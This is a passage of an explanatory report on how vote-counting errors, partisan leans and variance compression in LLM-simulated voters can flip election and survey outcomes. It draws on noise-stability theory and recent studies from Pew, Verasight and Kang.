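Gelman and colleagues also mention a slightly less crude model, in which all voters have the same probability of choosing party A, and that probability varies around 50% with a standard deviation of, say, 5 points. They consider this model too simple as well, but in it the chance of a wrong result depends on the number of voters. With 15% of ballots wrong, the wrong side would win about 3% of the time with 10,000 voters and 0.3% of the time with a million. If voters tossed coins instead, it would win 25% of the time in both cases.

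*Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* gives a related example in which voters' choices are positively correlated. Majority rule is then extremely stable against independent vote-counting errors, but small random changes in the signals voters respond to can still overturn the result.

The fixed-margin formula is more useful for simulating a particular vote, provided that earlier polls or elections give some idea of the margin. In most large votes, the arccosine formula badly overstates the risk that errors will change the outcome. O'Donnell defends the coin-toss model only as a way to compare voting rules when nothing else is known about the voters.

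### Majority is stablest

Some rules are more stable than majority rule, but only because they ignore most or all of the votes. If party A always wins, no error can change the outcome. If one voter is a dictator, the outcome flips only when that voter's ballot is wrong. When each ballot has a 1% chance of being wrong, that happens 1% of the time, compared with 6.4% under majority rule.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that once such rules are excluded, no rule beats majority rule by more than a negligible amount. Their theorem, "Majority Is Stablest", keeps the assumptions of fair-coin votes and independent errors and adds two conditions. The rule must be balanced, meaning that each party is equally likely to win, which excludes a guaranteed winner. Every voter must also have little influence, which excludes dictators.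 A voter's influence is the probability that changing that one ballot would change the outcome. Under majority rule it is about 0.8/√n, or 2.5% with 1,000 voters. The smaller the largest influence any voter has, the smaller the margin by which a balanced rule could beat majority rule.

According to O'Donnell, computer scientists conjectured the theorem in 2004 because they needed it to show how hard it is to divide a network in two while cutting as many of its links as possible. The theorem doesn't prove that majority rule is good, because, as Heilman points out, a rule under which the less popular candidate always wins is exactly as stable.

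The result does not require fair coins. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) extends it to voters who all lean the same way, each voting for one candidate with some probability other than one half. The most stable rule still compares the vote count with a threshold, though the threshold need not be half. Voters must still decide independently, which Heilman concedes is unrealistic for groups of friends who read the same news.

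Pollsters often give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the result a weighted majority. This weighting adds little to the risk that errors flip the outcome. Peres showed in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* that when voters choose by coin toss and errors are rare, a flip is at most about 25% more likely than under a simple majority, whatever the weights. An earlier proof by Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*, had not ruled out a much bigger effect.

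### Electoral colleges and other two-stage votes

In an electoral college, voters choose a winner in each state, and the states' results then decide the overall winner. Mossel analyzes a simple version in which all states have the same number of voters and one vote each. The arccosine formula applies twice, first to ballots and then to states. If 1% of ballots are wrong, about 6.4% of states get the wrong winner. The states then act like voters with a 6.4% error rate, so the national outcome flips about 16% of the time. For small e, the chance of a wrong result at each stage is roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate entering that stage, so the chance that the national outcome flips is roughly proportional to the fourth root of e.

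The figures below are for coin-tossing voters and a very large number of states.

| Ballots wrong | Flips under one national majority | Flips under a majority of states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 8 |
| 1% | 6.4% | 16% | 2.5 |
| 15% | 25% | 34% | 1.3 |

With a fixed number of states, the ratio stops growing once errors are so rare that usually no state has the wrong winner. For 51 equal states (the US states and Washington, D.C.), O'Donnell calculates a limit of about 5.7. Heilman reports that the ratio is still above 4 in computer simulations with realistic state sizes. Both figures apply to very rare errors, such as voting machine errors. When 15% of ballots are wrong, as in some simulated electorates, the second stage increases the risk by a much smaller factor, mainly because a single national count of coin-tossers' votes is already so unreliable.

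With realistic voters, a two-stage system is not necessarily more fragile than a popular vote. In *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, Geruso and Spears (2020) use a small theoretical model to show that either system can produce closer results, depending on how each party's supporters are spread across the states. In the United States, however, they find that the Electoral College is ten to a hundred times more likely to produce a close result than comparable popular votes. They estimate about a one-in-six chance that 75,000 or fewer ballots in a single state decide the presidency. In 2004, for example, Bush won the popular vote by about 3 million, but according to Heilman's survey, 59,301 switched votes in Ohio would have changed the result.

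Dividing a simulated electorate among states creates a further problem, because it leaves few voters in each. ElectionSim drew about one simulated voter for every 10,000 inhabitants, so a state of ten million people gets about 1,000. If the real margin there is 2 points, close to Ohio's in 2004, and 15% of ballots are wrong at random, the wrong candidate carries the state about 27% of the time. The wrong candidate would win less than once in 100,000 simulations in a single national count of 50,000 simulated voters with the same margin and error rate. Simulating more people in the closest states would help only if the model's mistakes about them are also independent.

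## Small one-sided errors in close votes

A language model can also predict the wrong vote for more of one candidate's voters than the other's. These errors don't fully cancel out, so a few percent of wrong ballots can change the winner of a close election.

### The two-way error table

Suppose the town elects a mayor from two candidates, A and B, and A's real share of the vote is s. Let a be the share of A's real supporters whose simulated ballots go to B, and b the share of B's real supporters whose simulated ballots go to A. Every voter belongs in one of four cells. The numbers in brackets are for 10,000 voters, with s = 52%, a = 10% and b = 5%.

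| | Simulated vote for A | Simulated vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Really votes for A | s(1 − a) (4,680) | sa (520) |
| Really votes for B | (1 − s)b (240) | (1 − s)(1 − b) (4,560) |

The column of simulated votes for A adds up to

simulated share of A = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

In the example, A's simulated share is 49.2%. The model gets 92.4% of the ballots right, but A loses the simulated vote by 1.6 points after winning the real one by 4. In the earlier 52 to 48 vote, random errors in 30% of the ballots still left the leader ahead, with 50.8% on average.

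If A really won, the simulation picks the wrong winner on average when

sa − (1 − s)b > s − 1/2.

The simulated vote picks the wrong winner when the share of the electorate that A loses on balance is greater than half of A's margin. Here A loses 5.2% of the electorate to B and gains 2.4% from B, for a net loss of 2.8 points. A net loss of 2 points would have produced a tie, so B wins the simulated vote.

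With m for A's real margin, the same condition becomes

a − b > m(1 − a − b).

If the two error rates are equal, the outcome never flips on average, as long as fewer than half of the ballots are wrong. If errors are rare, the outcome flips roughly when the gap between the two error rates is larger than the margin. For example, if 10% of A's votes are wrongly simulated as votes for B and 5% of B's as votes for A, B wins the simulated vote whenever A's real lead is below 5.9 points.

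Accuracy alone reveals little about which case applies. When 7.6% of the ballots are wrong, as in the example, A's simulated share can range from 44.4% (if every error hurts A) to 59.6% (if every error helps A). Even a 97% accurate model picks the wrong winner of a 52 to 48 vote if all its errors hurt A.

Adding more voters doesn't help and can make the wrong result more likely. If the model's mistakes about different people are independent, A wrongly loses the example election about 83% of the time with 1,000 voters and 99.9% of the time with 10,000.

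GPT-3 made errors like these in the 2020 test by Argyle and colleagues. If the reported vote shares and accuracy figure describe the same ballots, GPT-3 assigned about 14% of the Democrat's real voters to the Republican and only 6% of the Republican's to the Democrat. The Democrat still won the simulated count because the real lead in the survey was almost 18 points. At the same error rates, a Democrat with a real lead of less than 10 points would have lost, even though GPT-3 would still have predicted nearly nine in ten ballots correctly.

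### One-sided errors among digital twins

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) gives an example from opinion polling. In April 2026, 34% of US adults approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, but 46% of the simulated respondents did. Approval among simulated Democrats was 8%, close to the real 5%. Among simulated Republicans it was 88% instead of 69%, so at least 19 in every 100 of them approved when the real person did not. The small error among Democrats also overstated approval, so the two groups' errors could not cancel.

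This error didn't flip a majority, since both totals are below one half. But an error of 12 points would give a majority to a proposal that only 40% of people support.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In the first, GPT-4o-mini predicted the answers of 1,500 survey respondents from their demographic traits and party. It wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him, but its overall approval figure was off by only about four points. If half of the sample disapproved, those mistakes alone would raise approval by 10 points, so other mistakes must have offset much of this.

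On a question about housing, respondents chose between limiting local zoning rules so that builders could add more homes and leaving the rules unchanged. The simulation's errors about individual respondents didn't offset each other, and it put the wrong option ahead.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers built the best system they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from US Census Bureau data and used statistical models to estimate each one's party, ideology and 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then assigned probabilities to the possible answers to 16 questions. The results were off by 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress and by 2.1 points on Trump's approval. The average error across all questions was 6.6 points, and the largest was 12.8, on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela.

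Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as the formula above predicts for errors that don't cancel. Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the error to wrong guesses about people's politics in the profiles and about 3 points to the language model.

The errors were much larger within each party than nationally: 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The model made Democrats too conservative and Republicans too liberal. These errors partly cancel out in a country where the parties are about the same size. In a state with far more Republicans than Democrats, the same errors would make the total too Democratic.

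### Fourteen Senate races

Most tests of simulated voters use past elections, which the model may have read about during training. To avoid this, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated 14 competitive US Senate races before the midterm elections of November 2026. They published the results that month as Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 profiles from a detailed population table, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and the national balance between the parties in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each simulated person was to vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

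| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. All these errors are in the margin between the two parties, and errors in one party's share are half as large.

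Most of the gap between the two methods comes from the common lean. The square of the typical error equals the square of the lean plus the square of the variation around it. Without the lean, the simulated voters would have missed by about 6 points and the polls by about 5.

By itself, a lean of 5.7 points toward the Republicans reverses every Democratic win by less than 5.7 points and leaves every Republican win unchanged. A lean in this direction hurt accuracy in 2026, when the Democrats took nine seats from the Republicans and ended up with a 56 to 44 majority, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If the Republicans had narrowly won the closest of these races, forecasts with the same lean would probably have called more winners correctly.

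Verasight would benefit commercially if simulated polls failed, but real polls didn't do very well in its comparison either, getting four of the 14 races wrong.

The scores are also preliminary, because Verasight used the returns as of November 5, two days after Election Day. CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reports that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won only after a ranked-choice count two weeks after the election. Late ballots can also change the margins in other states. A different winner in one race could erase the polls' advantage in winners called, but their smaller average error depends less on any single race.

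The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Their profiles contain the least information about which party they will support, so any partisan lean in the model has more effect on its predictions for them.

### More states right, with larger errors

A simulation can predict more winners correctly than another even if its vote shares are much less accurate. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this when they reran ElectionSim, which Zhang and colleagues built from social media users, for the 2024 US presidential election and replaced its language model with a decision model. A decision model assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing an answer.

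The simulated electorate had about 330,000 voters, one for every 1,000 inhabitants. Each voter's profile contained their state, five demographic traits and recent posts. The decision model chose between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump twice, once with each name first, and the researchers averaged the probabilities of a Harris vote within each state.

The decision model called 47 of 51 states correctly, with an average error of 6.5 points in Harris's share. A saved run of the original system, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote each vote, called 46 correctly, but its average error was 3.1 points. The table lists Harris's share of the two-party vote in six of the states.

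| State | Real share | Decision model | Original ElectionSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 49.6% | 48.2% | 51.0% (wrong winner) |
| Pennsylvania | 49.1% | 53.4% (wrong winner) | 50.8% (wrong winner) |
| New Mexico | 53.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% (wrong winner) |
| New Hampshire | 51.4% | 68.6% | 60.4% |
| Alaska | 43.2% | 12.6% | 38.0% |
| Wyoming | 26.5% | 60.3% (wrong winner) | 34.6% |

In Wisconsin both systems were off by 1.4 points, the decision model toward Trump, who actually won the state, and the original system toward Harris. In Alaska the decision model was off by about 30 points but still had the right winner, because the error made Trump's win larger. An error of about the same size toward Harris gave her Wyoming, one of the most Republican states.

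Both systems leaned toward Harris, by an average of 3.7 points for the decision model and 2.3 points for the original. The effect of such a lean depends on its direction. If Harris's share were 2.3 points too high in every state, six states that Trump won would go to her: Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If it were 2.3 points too low everywhere, only Minnesota and New Hampshire would change sides, because Harris won fewer states narrowly than Trump did.

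Scores such as 46 of 51 also do not show which states are wrong. The original system and the decision model each call at least 90% of the states correctly, but neither elects Trump outright, who really won by 312 electoral votes to 226. Harris would win the presidency with 271 electoral votes under the original system's state results, and each candidate would have 269 under the decision model's.

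Another run suggests where the lean comes from. When Duan and colleagues gave a decision model only demographic profiles, its liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as its conservative Democrats defected to Trump. Real liberal Republicans may also defect more often, but every state this run got wrong was one that Trump had won, so it probably exaggerated the difference. The run used thousands of simulated voters per state, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

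### Right presidents and wrong parliaments in South Korea

Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, reran South Korean elections with 5,000 simulated voters each. Kang drew the voters' demographic traits from census records and used a long-running social survey to assign their political orientations. The main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, predicted the winner correctly in all three presidential elections but wrongly in both parliamentary elections, even though its average vote-share error was smaller in the parliamentary elections (4.9 points) than in the presidential ones (7.5 points).

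The table compares the real winner's actual and simulated leads. A negative number means the simulation put the real winner behind.

| Election | Average share error | Real lead | Simulated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2017 | 13.3 points | 17.1 points | 43.9 points |
| President, 2022 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |
| President, 2025 | 7.1 points | 8.3 points | 22.6 points |
| Parliament, 2020 | 5.3 points | 8.3 points | −0.9 points |
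| Parliament, 2024 | 4.4 points | 5.5 points | −3.0 points |

All three presidential simulations erred in the winner's favor, and both parliamentary ones erred in the loser's. Yoon Suk Yeol won the 2022 presidential election by 0.7 points, and the simulation overstated his lead by 4 points. An error of the same size in the other direction would have made his opponent the simulated winner.

The largest error was in the simulation of the 2017 election, which gave a third candidate, Ahn Cheol-soo, 0.9% of the vote when he actually got 21.4%. Most of the missing votes went to the winner, Moon Jae-in. Kang suspects that hindsight played a part, because models learn from texts written after the election that treat the winner as the dominant figure. Hindsight would help a simulation pick past winners without making its vote shares accurate. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as Ahn's simulated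 share rose to 18.8% when Kang rewrote the prompt to make him more prominent.

For the parliamentary elections, Kang asked the simulated voters to choose between unnamed party candidates. A simulation of the 2024 election that used the real candidates in 244 districts put the right party ahead, by 124 seats to 118. The real result was 155 to 86, and the simulation had the wrong winner in about a third of the districts.

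Five elections are too few to reliably measure how often a method predicts the winner. The progressive candidate or party won four of them, so always naming the progressives would have beaten Qwen3's three out of five. With only an instruction to pretend to be a Korean voter, two models in Kang's study came close to doing this. Their average error was 36.8 points with this prompt and 7.1 points with the full method, but they predicted the winner correctly in seven of ten contests with each.

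A model with a smaller average error doesn't always predict more winners correctly. Qwen3 had the smallest average error of the four models in the study, 6.5 points, and got three winners right, while DeepSeek-R1-8B had an average error of 9 points and got four right. The number of winners a simulation gets right depends on the size of its errors, the real margins, and which side the errors help.

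### The direction is hard to know in advance

Simulated voters don't always lean the same way, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed lean. In the same year that Verasight's simulated Senate voters were too Republican, Jonaitis and colleagues simulated the US House elections and got a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. They gave their simulated voters invented biographies and memories of major events, and showed some of them news before asking whether and how they would vote.

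The two results aren't fully comparable, because one study measured its error against votes and the other against polls. Even if the House polls were too Republican by as much as the Senate averages were, the House simulation would still be about 6 points too Democratic. The error didn't change which party led, because it enlarged a lead the Democrats already had in the polls. KSL reports that the Democrats won back the House.

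Two models can also lean in opposite directions on the same race. In the 2025 South Korean presidential election, Qwen3 gave the progressive Lee Jae-myung 61.3%, compared with his actual 49.4%. EXAONE, a model from the South Korean company LG, gave his conservative opponent 58.4% instead of 41.2%, so the wrong candidate won the simulated vote. Kang argues for combining models. Averaging these two would put Lee ahead with about 51%, but only because their errors happen to be in opposite directions.

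Even a single model's lean can change between elections held months apart. Qwen3's simulation of the March 2022 presidential election was about 4 points too favorable to the conservative candidate. In its simulation of the local elections that June, the progressive Democratic Party won 12 of the 17 contests for provincial governor or metropolitan mayor, compared with five in the real elections.

Pollsters face the same problem with real respondents. In August 2026, Morris (2026) discussed a chart by another election analyst, Ruffini, of Senate polls from August of the previous four election years. Those polls had overestimated the Democrats' margin by about 6 points on average, and about 70% of them erred in that direction. Correcting the 2026 polling averages based on this history would have moved them 6 points toward the Republicans. The averages in Verasight's comparison were already 3.8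 points too Republican, so the correction would have left them almost 10 points off.

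## Simulated voters who vary too little

A model with no political lean can still make one-sided errors if it gives similar people the same answer when real people like them disagree. The simulated answers then vary less than the answers of the people they represent, which is called variance compression.

Compression can occur at three levels. Within a single profile, the model might output "no" for all hundred people who match Ruth's description, when 38 of them vote "yes". Within a group, such as the town's pensioners, simulated members with different profiles might nearly all agree on a question that divides the real ones. Across the whole electorate, the simulated answers might cover too small a range, for example because no simulated voter picks either end of a scale. One level can be compressed without the others. If all simulated pensioners vote "no" and all simulated students vote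 "yes", both groups are too uniform, but the simulated town may look as divided as the real one.

### Why predictions vary less than people

Write Y for a person's answer and X for their profile. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, then splits into two parts by the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

The first part is the average variance among people who share a profile. The second is the variance between the average answers of different profiles.

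A model given only a profile cannot distinguish between people who share it. If it predicts the average answer for each profile, which minimizes squared error, the variation among people with the same profile disappears. That variation can be most of the total. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, which used data from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 31 facts about each person explained on average only 19% of the variance in answers to 15 attitude questions. Perfectly predicting the average answer from those facts would therefore produce answers with 19% of the real variance, or 44% of the real standard deviation.

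Ordinary statistical methods also reduce the variation in answers, for the same reason. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted answers to 14 questions in a Taiwanese election survey. The language models and the random forest, which combines many decision trees, used each person's demographic traits and answers to 28 other questions, while the logistic regression used only the demographic traits.

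| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Standard deviation, relative to real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |

Two of the three language models compressed the spread less than the random forest did, but they were also less accurate. Spread alone is no sign of quality, since votes decided by coin toss would also vary widely. The language models also had help from prompts that listed how the population as a whole had answered each question, which nobody knows before a real vote.

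Some researchers suspect that safety training makes models' answers more uniform. When Ku and colleagues removed its effects, the spread of gpt-oss's answers rose slightly, to 0.90, but the spread of Gemma3's answers fell to 0.45.

### How rounding can elect the loser

When a simulation of a yes-or-no vote picks the most likely answer for each profile, it removes the variation within that profile. It also rounds the profile's share of yes votes to 0% or 100%, which can change the winner.

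Suppose the town elects a mayor, and the model knows only which of two groups each voter belongs to.

| | Share of voters | Real support for A | Support if everyone gets the group's majority choice | Support if probabilities are counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 55% | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Group two | 45% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Whole town | 100% | 37.6% | 55% | 37.6% |

A loses the real vote by almost 25 points but wins the simulated vote by 10. The model isn't biased toward either candidate. It has the right probability for both groups, and it gets 64.6% of the ballots right, the best possible result for anyone who knows only the groups. Its errors still favor A, because it wrongly counts B's supporters in group one, who are 26.4% of the electorate, as votes for A, while the A supporters in group two that it wrongly counts for B are only 9%.

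The variance of the whole electorate would not reveal the problem, because it is about 0.235 (0.376 × 0.624) for the real voters and about 0.248 (0.55 × 0.45) for the simulated ones. The simulation removes all the disagreement within the groups, but it also widens the difference between them from 32 points to 100.

Accurate probabilities limit how much rounding can distort a two-option vote. Every voter the model assigns to A has at least a 50% chance of really supporting A, so rounding can at most double A's share, and it can't make a candidate with less than a quarter of the real vote win. With more options, rounding can also leave a small party with no votes if it is no voter's most likely choice.

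More informative profiles help. Suppose another trait divides group one into two halves, with 90% support for A in one and 14% in the other. The average is still 52%, but now the simulation rounds only half of the group up to A. A's simulated share falls to 27.5%, which is too low, but the simulation picks the right winner. In two-party elections, party affiliation often helps in the same way, because it puts most voters' probabilities close to 0 or 1. Rounding is more likely to distort the result of a referendum that divides both parties.

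### Counting probabilities instead of votes

Adding up the probabilities avoids the rounding, as the last column of the table shows. Random draws also give A 37.6% on average, but they reduce the share of correct ballots from 65% to 58%. Choosing the method with the best individual accuracy would therefore produce the wrong mayor.

Tests on language models support the switch. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared asking models for a single answer with asking them how likely each answer was. It scored the results by a measure of the difference between two distributions, where 0 means identical. On questions from the General Social Survey, single answers scored 0.056 to 0.090 and stated probabilities 0.011 to 0.023. On the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes in dozens of countries, single answers scored 0.23 to 0.38 and probabilities about 0.04. Drawing many answers may not work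 as well as asking for the probabilities. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), earlier research found that models came closer to real opinion when they stated the distribution than when they generated 30 sample answers.

Counting probabilities does not correct wrong probabilities. If the model estimated group one's support for A at 75% instead of 52%, A would win the simulated vote with 50.25%. It is also not obvious which probabilities to count. A researcher can use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next words, or ask it to write down percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how often these two methods disagree even about which answer is most likely. If they disagree for enough voters, they can produce different winners from the same model.

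Fractional votes also contain no complete ballots, so they don't reveal how many voters want both of two projects.

### How much variation language models lose

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found some of the most severe losses of variation. They gave GPT-5.4 a description of each of 2,012 people in Singapore, based on 14 demographic traits, and generated 30 simulated versions of each person. On 27 questions about immigration and morality, the simulated answers kept on average 24% of the standard deviation of the real answers. The share was no higher when the model answered all the questions at once. A question that keeps 24% of its standard deviation keeps about 6% of its variance.

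On eight questions, the 60,360 simulated answers showed no variation. One of them asked whether immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. The mean and standard deviation of the real answers imply that about two thirds of people agreed and nearly a fifth disagreed, but every simulated person agreed. A simulated majority vote on this question would produce the right winner but overstate the share who agreed by about 33 points.

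Compression like this also shifts averages. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans rated benefit fraud 2.5 on average, while the simulated ones all rated it 1. Since nobody can answer below 1, removing the more tolerant minority can only lower the average. When opinion is lopsided, losing variation biases the result toward the majority.

Profiles with only demographic traits probably explain part of this, given how strongly the logistic regression in Taiwan compressed answers. The European study's profiles also included how much a person cares about 21 values, such as tradition or equality. Its two models lost less variation overall, but the variation they kept was of a different kind. All figures in the table are relative to the variance of the real answers.

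| | Variance explained by the profile | Variance not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 19.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 25.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8% | 14.7% | 61.5% |

*Answering the persona, not the person* calls this over-determination, meaning that the profile determines the simulated answer much more strongly than it determines the real one. The total variation in Gemini's answers is not far below that of real people, so Gemini would do fairly well on a check of overall spread. But the profile accounts for about 70% of Gemini's variation, compared with 19% for people.

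The models relied heavily on the profile but still weren't good at predicting individuals. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the people it was simulating, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. An ordinary regression using the same 31 facts reached 0.44, although it had the advantage of learning from other participants' real answers.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly does not restore the missing variation. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 profiles, the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance that profiles leave unexplained among real people. Removing the three most influential facts for each question made the simulated answers more uniform, even though having less information should make a person harder to predict. The most common answer's average share rose from 45% to 55%. A model with less information about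 a voter may fall back on a standard answer.

### Near-unanimous groups

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) shows how reduced variation affects simulated social and political groups. Each of Pew's detailed digital twins gave one answer per question. Pew chose this design partly so that two similar twins could answer differently, as two similar people might.

Simulated members of a group often agreed with each other more than real members did. Among simulated Hispanic adults, 97% said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the soccer World Cup, compared with 42% of real ones. Among simulated Republicans, 95% had a favorable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real ones. Among simulated Democrats, 86% thought it was bad for the country that some people have more than a billion dollars, compared with 45% of real ones.

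The question about billionaires would produce an outcome flip if it were put to a vote. Respondents could say that billionaires' fortunes were good, bad or neither. If both parties were the same size, "neither" would beat "bad" by about 50% to 30% among real people, but "bad" would win by about 48% to 35% among the twins. The simulated Republicans were close to the real ones, so nearly all of the error came from the simulated Democrats, who were too uniform.

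Strong opinions were also rarer among simulated voters. Among real Democrats, 44% were very unfavorable toward Israel and 37% were somewhat unfavorable. Among simulated Democrats, only 9% were very unfavorable and 68% were somewhat unfavorable. A yes-or-no vote would hide this error, but a rule that lets voters express how strongly they feel would not.

### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

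Pew's results exaggerate the differences between groups. The gap between Hispanic and other adults on the World Cup grew from 17 points to 75, and the gap between the parties on billionaires from 31 points to 77. Qi and colleagues likewise got a gender gap about three times too large. But Verasight's best simulation understated the differences between the parties, because its Democrats were too conservative and its Republicans too liberal.

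The studies might conflict because they counted answers differently. Pew recorded single answers, Qi and colleagues kept each voter's most frequent answer, and Verasight used probabilities. Rounding exaggerates a gap when the majorities of two groups disagree, as with the 52% and 20% in the mayoral election, but erases it when they agree. If support for A were 45% in one group and 20% in the other, both would round to zero. Single answers could therefore produce gaps that are too large on some questions and too small on others.

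This happened in the European study, which used single answers throughout. The study compared the differences between profiles in the models' answers with the differences among real people, with a score of 1 meaning they were about the right size. Gemini scored 2.0 on whether most people can be trusted, so it doubled the real differences. On interest in politics, Gemini scored 0.28 and GPT-5-mini 0.21, because both described almost everyone as "quite interested". Studies can therefore disagree about group differences even if they all record votes in the same way.

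Rounding can't easily explain the most extreme results, though. It pushes a group toward its own most common answer. Among real Hispanic adults, the most common answer to the World Cup question was "not at all likely", at 28%, but almost no simulated Hispanic adults gave it. Pew attributes the error to stereotyping, and adding up probabilities would not remove a stereotype already in them. Rounding also can't explain Verasight's small party gap, because Verasight didn't round. Its probabilities may have been too similar for the two parties. Verasight also had to estimate each simulated person's party and ideology, and mislabeled partisans may have made the two groups look more alike.

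A more promising explanation is that models rely too much on traits that sound relevant to the question. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance between profiles was about five times as large in the models' answers as in people's. GPT-5-mini based its answers mostly on how much the person valued following rules. It made too little use of the person's country, which was often the best predictor of real answers.

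The same idea fits Pew's examples, in which being Hispanic has an obvious connection to soccer and being a Democrat to billionaires. It also fits a result in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), where the connection between living in a city and opening windows is less obvious. City residents kept their windows open 0.41 standard deviations longer than county residents, but the simulated gap was only 0.07. However, no simple rule about which traits sound relevant would have predicted another error in the same simulation. It predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a much shorter time than White respondents (a gap of 0.41 standard deviations), when they actually kept them open slightly longer.

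Measuring how much the counting method contributes would require asking one model about the same people in both ways and comparing the gaps between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* made this kind of comparison for overall distributions.

A simulation can get the gaps between groups about right and still make people within each group too similar. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. With each step up a ten-step income scale, real satisfaction rose by 0.22 points on average and simulated satisfaction by 0.24 to 0.28 points, so the simulated differences between income groups were only slightly too large. But within the groups, the standard deviation of simulated satisfaction was 24% to 60% too small.

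### The right answers from the wrong voters

A simulation can get the share of every answer right on every question and still lack voters who resemble many of the real ones. Suppose ten people vote on a library and a swimming pool. Six want both and four want neither. In the simulation, two want both, four want only the library and four want only the pool, so no simulated voter matches the four real people who want neither. Each project has 60% support in reality and in the simulation, so the simulation gets separate votes on them right. But if the town holds a single vote on the two projects together, and people vote "yes" only if they want both, the package passes the real vote by 6 to 4 and fails the simulated one by 8 to 2.

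Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this problem with the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated one. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, the distance that only the 5% of people with the worst matches exceed, and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors:

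coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from real to simulated people) / (95th percentile of distances from real to other real people).

A value of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as a second sample of real people would. Higher values mean unusual real people have no close match among the simulated ones.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on US participants in the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They compared groups of 100 simulated people with groups of 100 real people who shared up to eight traits. They also tested three statistical methods that use no language model. The first drew each answer independently from the shares among real people, so it did not reproduce any links between answers. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced the links between pairs of questions. The third, a latent class model, treated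 each group as a mix of two types of people and drew answers independently from the shares within each type.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
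| The same models, with answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws. Correcting the share of each answer helped, but they still did clearly worse than the copula. Although the comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the statistical methods were fitted to the same people they had to cover, it shows that getting the shares right is not enough.

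Some models compressed whole ballots, producing only people who were close to typical real people. On the election survey, others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample. More randomness would not have fixed those simulated voters, because they already varied, but in the wrong way. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0.1 to 1.5 moved each model's coverage gap by at most 0.033.

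The coverage gap matters for rules that depend on combinations of answers, but it doesn't measure how often an outcome flips. Even under those rules, a large gap may do no harm if the missing voters wouldn't have changed the result.

Simulating more people reduces the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones in the World Values Survey, independent draws reached a gap of 1.00, while the three language models tested at that size were still between 1.09 and 1.13. The standard prompt included at most three of each simulated person's earlier answers. Including all of them reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, though it stayed above the copula's.

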